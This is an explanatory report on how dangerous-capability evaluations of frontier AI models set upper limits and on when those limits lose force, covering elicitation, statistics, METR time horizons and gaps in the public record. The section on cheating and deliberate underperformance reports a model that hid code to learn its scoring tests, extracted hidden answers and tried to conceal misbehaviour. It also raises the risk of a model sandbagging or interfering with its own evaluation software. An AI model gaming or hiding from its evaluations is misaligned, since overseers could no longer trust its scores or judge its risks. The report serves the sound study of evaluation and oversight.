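# How well past evaluation results forecast when AI capability tests stop ruling out dangerous performance

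## Why developers rely on tests that a model fails

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. It may be a set of exam questions, a programming or hacking task, or an experiment in which volunteers do laboratory work with the model's help. Most evaluations serve ordinary purposes, such as comparing products, but some test for abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models usually run these tests before a release. The common subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

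Developers began to tie test results to release decisions in 2023. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy. Each policy centers on a promise to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each risk area, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws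 in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards even while the model is still under development. (In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

So a lot depends on which side of the line a model falls. For several years, the main evidence that a model was on the safe side was that it did badly on capability tests.

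### The argument from inability

Nobody can ethically test directly whether a model has reached a threshold. No developer, for example, will help a novice make a pathogen to see whether the model was useful. Evaluators instead rely on rule-out tests, which use easier and safer tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do. If the model fails, they take that as evidence that it is below the threshold.

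Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the basic reasoning that a model must be safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation non-profit METR, told the publication that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. (Benchmarks are standard tests used to compare models.) OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence to deploy them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds.

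A model that cannot help with a weapon cannot help a criminal who talks it out of its refusals or a thief who copies its files, so the developer does not have to prove anything about its users or its security. Once a model can help, the developer has to argue that its countermeasures will hold against people, and possibly the model itself, trying to defeat them, which is harder to test. Transformer described testing of countermeasures as rudimentary at the time, and Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on it.

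*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several ways to make the argument, roughly in order of the resources they require. The one that requires the fewest is to compare the new model with an older one. If the older model was safe enough to release without safeguards and the new one scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the new one is presumably safe too. This works for models behind the frontier but is of little use for a model that outperforms all earlier ones.

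For such a model, evaluators focus on bottlenecks, the steps in a harmful project where people without rare expertise usually get stuck. If experts believe that novices trying to make a biological weapon get stuck on laboratory technique, evaluators test whether the model could get a novice past that point, often with troubleshooting questions that specialists have also answered. If a novice using the model still performs far below expert level, the evaluators take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when performance approaches that of an expert. The experts may also have picked the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model could fail the test and still help an attacker in a way nobody examined.

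The most expensive method is to simulate a large part of the harmful project with harmless stand-ins and compare people who have the model with people who do not.

OpenAI's framework requires automated evaluations of every covered model. Each evaluation has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies, but it doesn't have to when the scores are low.

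Anthropic has since loosened the link between particular tests and particular decisions. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists capability thresholds, including helping novices with known chemical or biological weapons, substituting for the scarce experts who could design new ones, and fully automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. But the company says it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed them, and it calls for "a strong argument" for safety instead. That argument can still include evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. For instance, Anthropic expects that the first safety cases about the risk of an AI system sabotaging the organisation using it may rely heavily on what the system cannot do.

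### What a low score is worth

A model can do badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit its best performance. Elicitation uses prompts, tools, further training and computing budget to get that performance. A model that fails a research task from memory might complete it with a web browser and more computing time. OpenAI therefore tries to test a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the strongest settings and the best available supporting software.

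OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get the model to do. A test that rules out dangerous performance has to provide a ceiling, so developers usually add a margin for techniques that nobody has found yet. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for improvement or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

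A developer can use a test result to defend an upper limit on a model's capability, meaning the highest capability still compatible with that result at a stated confidence level. If a model fails a task in all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate may still be above zero. A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time would fail 30 times in a row in about one case out of 20, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 9.5%. Whether that is reassuring depends on the task and on how many attempts an attacker could make.

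Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and evaluators can no longer tell them apart. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search would not give the answers away, appeared in 2023, and models reached human level on it within a year. Models approached expert scores even faster on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills. It came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer. The test was not yet strictly saturated, since the model still got a quarter of the answers wrong, but a gap of about four percentage points was too small to support the argument that the model was far below the experts.

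How dangerous a model is depends on uplift, the improvement in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it, so a high score alone does not make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five people succeeded without the model, 4.7 times the odds would mean a little over half succeeding with it. People who can write a protocol may still be unable to carry it out. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, run with models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-step task.

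For long computer tasks, evaluators often use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The measure is convenient for forecasting because it puts old and new models on one scale and because time horizons have been rising quickly. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

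### The question to forecast

The threshold (T), the model's true capability (C) and the upper limit from a test (U) can be placed on one scale. As long as U is below T, the developer can say that the test rules out a dangerous level of capability. The bound is lost when U passes T. The forecasting question is when a new model will first do so well that the available tests no longer support the claim that it is below the threshold.

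Asking when a test will stop ruling out dangerous performance is different from asking when a model will be dangerous, which is closer to asking when C will reach T. In a made-up example, the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours. One model has an estimated horizon of 3 hours and an upper limit of 8, so the test comfortably rules out that it has reached the threshold. A later model has an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an upper limit of 50. The estimate is still less than a third of the threshold, but the developer can no longer rule out that the model has reached it.

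If the tests are sound and the testers try hard, U will almost always be above C, and the tests will stop ruling out dangerous performance before the model is capable of it. If elicitation was poor, U can be below C, and a model may cross the threshold while its developer sincerely reports that it has not. The forecast date therefore doesn't predict when harm will occur or guarantee that everything before it is safe.

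OpenAI went through the two stages separately in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The results behind this announcement were only days old. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls, but it did not yet claim that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It reported that finding in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, 25 days later, after more evaluations.

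In biology, the gap has lasted much longer. In the post introducing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. The results were also not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the safeguards as a precaution. A forecast of when tests will stop ruling out dangerous performance predicts when a developer will enter that zone, but not how long it will stay there.

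### Why the date matters in advance

Developers need to know in advance when a test will stop ruling out dangerous performance, because safeguards take time to build and developers' own rules can require them to stop work if the safeguards are late. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company must halt further development if a model reaches the Critical level before the company has specified adequate protections. Evaluators also need to know which tests will soon stop being useful.

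Regulators also have a stake, since they have built on the same policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators there have started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and officials who read them must judge how long the evidence will stay valid. Demand for such evidence may grow, since OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

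Existing tests are fairly quick to run. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons with older models take days, and that bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Making a new test takes months, and a large part of the cost is human comparison data. To know that a task is a "32-hour task", evaluators have to pay skilled people to do it. Collecting two such baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and more if some attempts fail. Ten specialists would need eight weeks of full-time work. At $300 an hour, this would cost $960,000, excluding the cost of designing and checking the tasks.

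Experiments with human participants take even longer. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial in biology and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The Forum doubts that running such studies for every model is feasible, and suggests using them periodically to gauge the general level of risk.

The delay also means that evaluators should build tasks harder than current models require. If a new set of tasks takes six months to make and the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, models will be able to handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the time the set is ready. Tasks that looked just hard enough at the start would then be too easy.

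## When a failed test sets an upper limit, and when it stops

Harder tasks are worth their cost only if evaluators can conclude something from a model's failure on them. To get from "the model failed" to "the model is below the capability threshold", they need five premises:

1. Any model able to cause the harm could pass the test.
2. The model failed by more than measurement error.
3. The testers' elicitation came close to the best available.
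4. The model was neither underperforming on purpose nor gaming the scorer.
5. Tools and fine-tuning that appear later will not close the gap.

If any of these premises is false, a model with a low score could still be above the threshold. The "95%" that evaluators attach to an upper limit covers only measurement error. Someone who is 95% sure of each of the five premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 77% sure that all five hold.

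### The test has to be easier than the harm

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February 2026, explains why a dangerous model should be able to pass the test. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds at the time was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works for the company remotely. To test for this, the company used a suite of research tasks, including scaled-down versions of its own staff's projects. Anthropic reasons that a model unable to do most of these tasks would not meet expectations for a new researcher, so a low score is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold.

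Developers often don't explain how their test results support their conclusions about dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, and did not explain what score would have changed that conclusion.

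Even where a developer does explain the link, the tasks that people expect to be harder may not be harder for a model. Anthropic had an earlier checkpoint for the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It tested for this with 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, each expected to take an engineer more than an hour. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24, just short of the 22.5 required. Yet it passed most of the tests for the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic considers harder. The company had already put in place the security that goes with the checkpoint. Anyone who looked only at the 45 problems would have ruled out an ability that the model probably had. The usual remedy is to require failure on several different tests before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

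The threshold can also be too high. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems do all the research work, including the engineering and experiments, while humans still choose its direction. AI progress could then speed up enormously, with much the same risks as full replacement, even though no researcher had been fully replaced. Anthropic has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, but its measurements for that threshold are preliminary.

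Evaluators can leave a safety margin by choosing a test that is much easier than causing the harm. But models will pass an easier test sooner, perhaps years before any of them is dangerous.

### Measurement error and the size of the upper limit

Suppose that a model tries 50 independent tasks and fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

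(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The test therefore rules out a success rate above about 5.8% on tasks of this kind. (Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives nearly the same answer.) The upper limit is 26% with ten failed tasks, 45% with five, and 95% with one, which excludes almost nothing.

This upper limit assumes that the failed tests are independent. METR's suite for measuring time horizons has about 230 tasks, but they belong to only about 80 families of similar tasks (METR, 2026). If 50 failed tasks came from ten families of near-copies, the upper limit would be closer to 26% than to 5.8%. Repeating the same task doesn't help much either, because ten failures on one task are mostly evidence about that task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's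 GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

As models improve, evaluators run out of tasks that the models still fail. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), whose author works at METR. Even if the 19 tasks were independent, 14 successes would be compatible with a model that can sometimes solve up to 89% of such tasks.

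METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding where it crosses 50%. To get a firm upper limit, it needs tasks so long that the model mostly fails them. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and the model fails so few of the longest ones that the curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond that length. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the top of that range is more than twice the length of the longest task.

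In November 2025, METR could still describe OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk incremental improvement, with a time horizon of under six hours even at the top of its interval. A month later, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval was already much wider.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 |
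| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 5.5 |

In three months, the estimate rose to about 4.4 times its earlier value and the upper limit to about 11 times. A developer with a 40-hour threshold could have ruled out that the two older models had reached it, but not that Opus 4.6 had. Part of the rise came from METR (2026) enlarging its test suite in January. The new suite raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and for GPT-5 by 55%, though neither model had changed.

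Small choices now move the result a long way. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task might have turned an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, METR's figure before it corrected a modelling mistake, into eight or 20. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available, the corrected estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.)

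METR thinks that it has probably overestimated how long people need for most of its longest tasks, which would make the best models look better than they are. A rough correction lowers these models' 50% time horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. That is a good reason to expect the true value to be well below 66 hours, but it doesn't restore the upper limit, because a 30% cut would still leave the top of the interval at about 46 hours and the correction is very uncertain.

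### Elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps). The model could run commands and Python code and edit files, with at most 50 messages per problem. It solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. This is a 2024 result, and current models score far higher, but it shows how much a score can depend on the testers. If a developer had decided that any score below 50% ruled out danger, the first result would have ruled it out and the second would not.

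Part of that gap may have little to do with general ability. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the best scaffolds often contain knowledge about the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again. Someone attacking an unfamiliar computer network would not have that kind of knowledge. But attackers can adapt their software to a target, and they may have more time to do so than evaluators have before a release.

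Large gaps have also appeared in tests that developers ran for safety reasons. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta's model scored 5% on a set of cyber tests, and other researchers raised the score to 100% with better elicitation. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so they do not show how large a typical gap is.

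A small gain from better elicitation is not always reassuring. Pimpale and colleagues found much less difference between simple and advanced scaffolds on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and suspected that people had put far less effort into eliciting good performance there. Better elicitation also can't raise a score much when it is already near the maximum. Anthropic found a prompt that improved Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 80.84% to 81.4%.

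Testers can never prove that they found the best method, but they can try the best public scaffolds and allow many attempts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 trials of each of its AI research tests and reported the highest score in most cases.

### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

Evaluators also have to know that a score reflects honest effort. METR (2026) had trouble establishing this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

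Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours.

None of these treatments gives a usable upper limit. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for something it never did. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical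 threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Better checking can help, though reviewers can only re-score the cheating they notice. METR searches for suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and several people review them before it changes a score. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so testers may be able to reduce cheating by rewriting them.

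Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot, because a faked failure can look like a real one. Testers look for it partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. METR had access to the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often had a good idea of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI told METR about cases in which the model tried to conceal misbehavior. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI caught and shared these incidents. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehavior, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

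The evaluation software can also be a weak point. Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix problems in the software that was evaluating it. The company saw no evidence that the model had dangerous goals and didn't think the risk was significant, but acknowledged that a model with such goals could interfere with its own evaluation this way.

### Tools that arrive after the test

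A developer tests a model for a few weeks, but people can keep improving its scaffold, the software around it, for as long as they can use the model. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on a computer chip. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 made the program up to 190 times faster, just short of the 200-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 times, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with about 40 hours. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools, more than any fundamental limit, may be holding the model back.

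This was only one task, and both numbers are the best of many attempts. Other tasks might gain nothing from the same scaffold. Still, a developer can allow for such gains by setting a low passing threshold. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, because it thought people could probably raise a 10% success rate much higher with little effort.

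Developers can also repeat their tests when better tools appear. That works if the model runs only on the developer's own servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. Retesting helps little once the model's files are public or stolen, because others can keep improving the model indefinitely. For those models, a developer needs the gap to be wide enough to remain after years of improvements by other people.

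### What Anthropic's tests could no longer exclude

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to show that its newest model, Opus 4.6, was unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had been confident that any score below 0.6 on its suite of research tasks ruled out that ability, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the threshold with 0.604.

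Another suite tests whether the model can improve machine learning code. Opus 4.6 passed the cut-off on most of its tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On one task, it made a program for training a small language model run 34 times as fast, when a fourfold speedup represents four to eight hours of expert work. It fell short on the hardest version of a forecasting problem and on writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the complex tests and needed 90%. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the suite was "no longer useful as rule-out evidence" and decided to stop using it.

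The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold and that others had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 expected the model to reach that level within three months.

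METR found that count inaccurate. One of the five never directly answered the question, so only 15 people had said that the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which someone could choose whether they thought the probability was 1% or 45%. Anthropic had also told staff that the survey would help it decide whether to rule the threshold out, and had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but thought they could still bias the result. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people can judge such things well.

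Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had clearly said no, the formula used for the 50 failed tasks would give an upper limit of 17% on the share of staff who would say yes. That limit would apply only to employees' beliefs about the model, which may differ from what it can do.

Besides the survey, staff reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new and keeping track of large codebases. Anthropic also found that the model failed a significant number of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for a new researcher. These observations point to weaknesses, but nobody had turned them into a test with a cut-off. Anthropic described its argument as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

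### Saturation, loss of the bound and crossing the threshold

A test is saturated when models score near its maximum, which is different from a developer losing the upper limit that the test set on a model's capability. Either can happen without the other, and neither means that a model has crossed the threshold. People often use "saturated" more loosely for any test whose results are no longer reassuring, as Anthropic does in its system card.

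Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench's challenges when given 30 attempts at each, so Anthropic could no longer use the benchmark to track progress. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at the time, so there was no upper limit to compare with a threshold, and none was lost when the benchmark became saturated.

In practice, a developer loses the upper limit when a model scores above the cut-off the developer had set for ruling the threshold out. On Anthropic's suite of research tasks, this happened at a score of about 0.6, when Opus 4.6 had yet to solve many of the tasks. On METR's suite, the developer loses the limit at the same time as the suite runs out of tasks that are hard enough for the model. Scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch up near the maximum, but Lee explains that METR's interval widens when a model starts solving the hardest tasks.

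A developer may also lose the upper limit from one test and keep it from another. In biology, Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass the rule-out cut-offs on all six short computational tasks in one set. Anthropic also had experts with PhDs use the model to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their instructions averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have worried only if the average had been below 1.8. It had lowered this cut-off from 4.5 after consulting experts, which makes the model easier to rule out, but 6.6 is above both. So Anthropic could still argue that the model was below its next biology threshold, though with less certainty than it wanted.

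Crossing the threshold is a change in what the model can do, and evaluators have to infer it from tests, experiments and use. It may happen long after the test stops setting an upper limit on the model's capability or, if elicitation was poor, before then.

When a test stops setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities, this does not show that the model is dangerous. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's data are compatible with either end. When other researchers raised the score of Meta's model from 5% to 100%, they showed that Meta's argument was wrong, but Stein-Perlman still thought that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Similarly, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* likewise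 supported the decision to release the model but argued that the system for making such decisions had broken down.

The sceptics are right that a developer can have good reasons to believe a model is safe after its tests stop ruling out danger, but those reasons may come too late or depend on the future resembling the past. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on months of use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is useful evidence while progress is steady but would not reveal a model that had suddenly jumped ahead.

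## What the record of past evaluations contains

The long-term trend that METR relied on for GPT-5.6 Sol is a line through the scores of models released since 2019. METR has changed its tasks, software and calculations since it first published that line, and other testers have revised their benchmarks too. Anyone who fits a trend to such scores assumes they all measure the same thing on the same scale, which is only partly true.

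### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a test result in a form that can be simplified to

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ is the model's ability on the day of the test. The function h represents one version of a benchmark, which turns ability into a score. The score also depends on the prompts and scaffold (p), the computing budget (r), the scorer (j) and random error (ε). Costa does not try to estimate these terms. The equation lists what a forecaster has to hold constant, or correct for, before treating a rise in Y as a rise in θ.

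METR has changed its test setup over the course of its time-horizon series. In January 2026, it switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The intervals overlap widely, so much of this could be chance, but METR found that o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR also chooses a scaffold for each new model, so neighbouring points on its chart may come from different scaffolds. Scoring can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or over 270, depending on how METR treated cheating.

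The date matters because companies update models without renaming them. METR tested versions of GPT-4 from March and November 2023. On its old tasks, the November version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, up from 5.4 for the March version. On its current tasks, the two horizons are almost the same, at 3.6 minutes for November and 3.5 for March.

### An audit of the public record

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data, concluded that the data could not support forecasts without strong extra assumptions, and published an audit of the data instead. The audit covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. It records 144 dated events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results, and 20 others, such as corrections and discoveries that test questions had leaked into training data.

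Many forecasts relate a model's capability to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. These forecasts require a capability result and a compute figure for the same model, and Costa found both for only seven of the 62 models.

| Type of system | Number | With a training-compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
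| Open-weight (anyone can download the model) | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps are systematic because companies decide what to disclose. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate, so a forecaster cannot check whether the relationship seen in older models still holds for the newest ones, which are closest to the capability thresholds.

The zero for open-weight models makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. METR's update log includes two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but METR measured them before January 2026, when it still used its old task suite. Costa used time horizons only from the new suite.

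The record also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's time horizon program supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the sample, or 73.2%. Costa calculates the effective number of sources by dividing one by the sum of the sources' squared shares. The result is 1.85, although 16 sources appear in the sample. An error in METR's tasks or calculations could affect most of the record, and Costa points out that no other program has measured the same models for long enough to reveal it.

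METR's share may be lower than 73.2% if related measurements are combined. Costa's audit includes both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 models, which would account for all 52 of METR's measurements, and METR calculates both horizons from the same curve. Counting each model once would leave METR with 26 of 45 measurements, or 58%. The audit is also a single-author preprint. Costa chose systems partly because they were useful for comparing compute with time horizons, which favors METR, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The percentages may therefore not hold for AI evaluation as a whole.

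Some of the most capable models are missing from the public record. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and warns readers not to treat its chart as complete. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. Companies also have stronger, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump, but that this explanation fails once internal models are included.

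### Joining two versions of a test

METR's January update expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite.

If the new suite had simply made every time horizon 20% longer, a forecaster could divide the new values by 1.2 and carry on. Costa tested for such a constant shift with seven models that METR had measured on both versions, by fitting the line

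log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

A slope (b) of 1 would mean that every horizon changed by the same factor. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old suite differ by a factor of about 2.3 (2^1.206) on the new one, so the gap between weak and strong models is wider.

METR's January estimates for the first version of GPT-4 and for GPT-5, two models released just under 29 months apart, show how this affects a trend.

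| Suite used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite for both | 5.4 min | 138 min | 26 times | 6.2 months |
| Old for GPT-4, new for GPT-5 | 5.4 min | 214 min | 40 times | 5.4 months |
| New suite for both | 3.5 min | 214 min | 61 times | 4.9 months |

A forecaster who combines scores from the old and new suites into one series gets a growth rate that matches neither suite. Another easy mistake is to combine the old suite's growth rate with the new suite's latest score. If that predicted that models would reach some threshold in 24 months, using Costa's slope instead would shorten the wait to about 20 months.

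The slope is uncertain. The lower end of its interval is barely above 1, and leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 models measured on both versions. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR gives them wide intervals. METR's own comparison points in the same direction, with a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. However, it uses much of the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

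The change of suite hardly affects the growth rate measured over a longer period. METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, joined them to the new ones, and got a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as before. Other analysts also join the versions, as in an appendix to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Joining them is fairly safe for describing seven years of progress but riskier for forecasting the next year, because that forecast depends most on the recent growth rate, which is also the most sensitive to the choice of tasks.

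The upper limit for a single model can also change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new suite raised the estimate slightly but lowered the top of the interval from about 21 hours to about 12. A developer whose threshold was 15 hours could have used the new suite, but not the old one, to rule out that the model had reached it.

Costa also compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was close to 1 on one scale and almost 2 on another. The tests have different questions and answer formats, so there may be no single correct way to convert scores between them.

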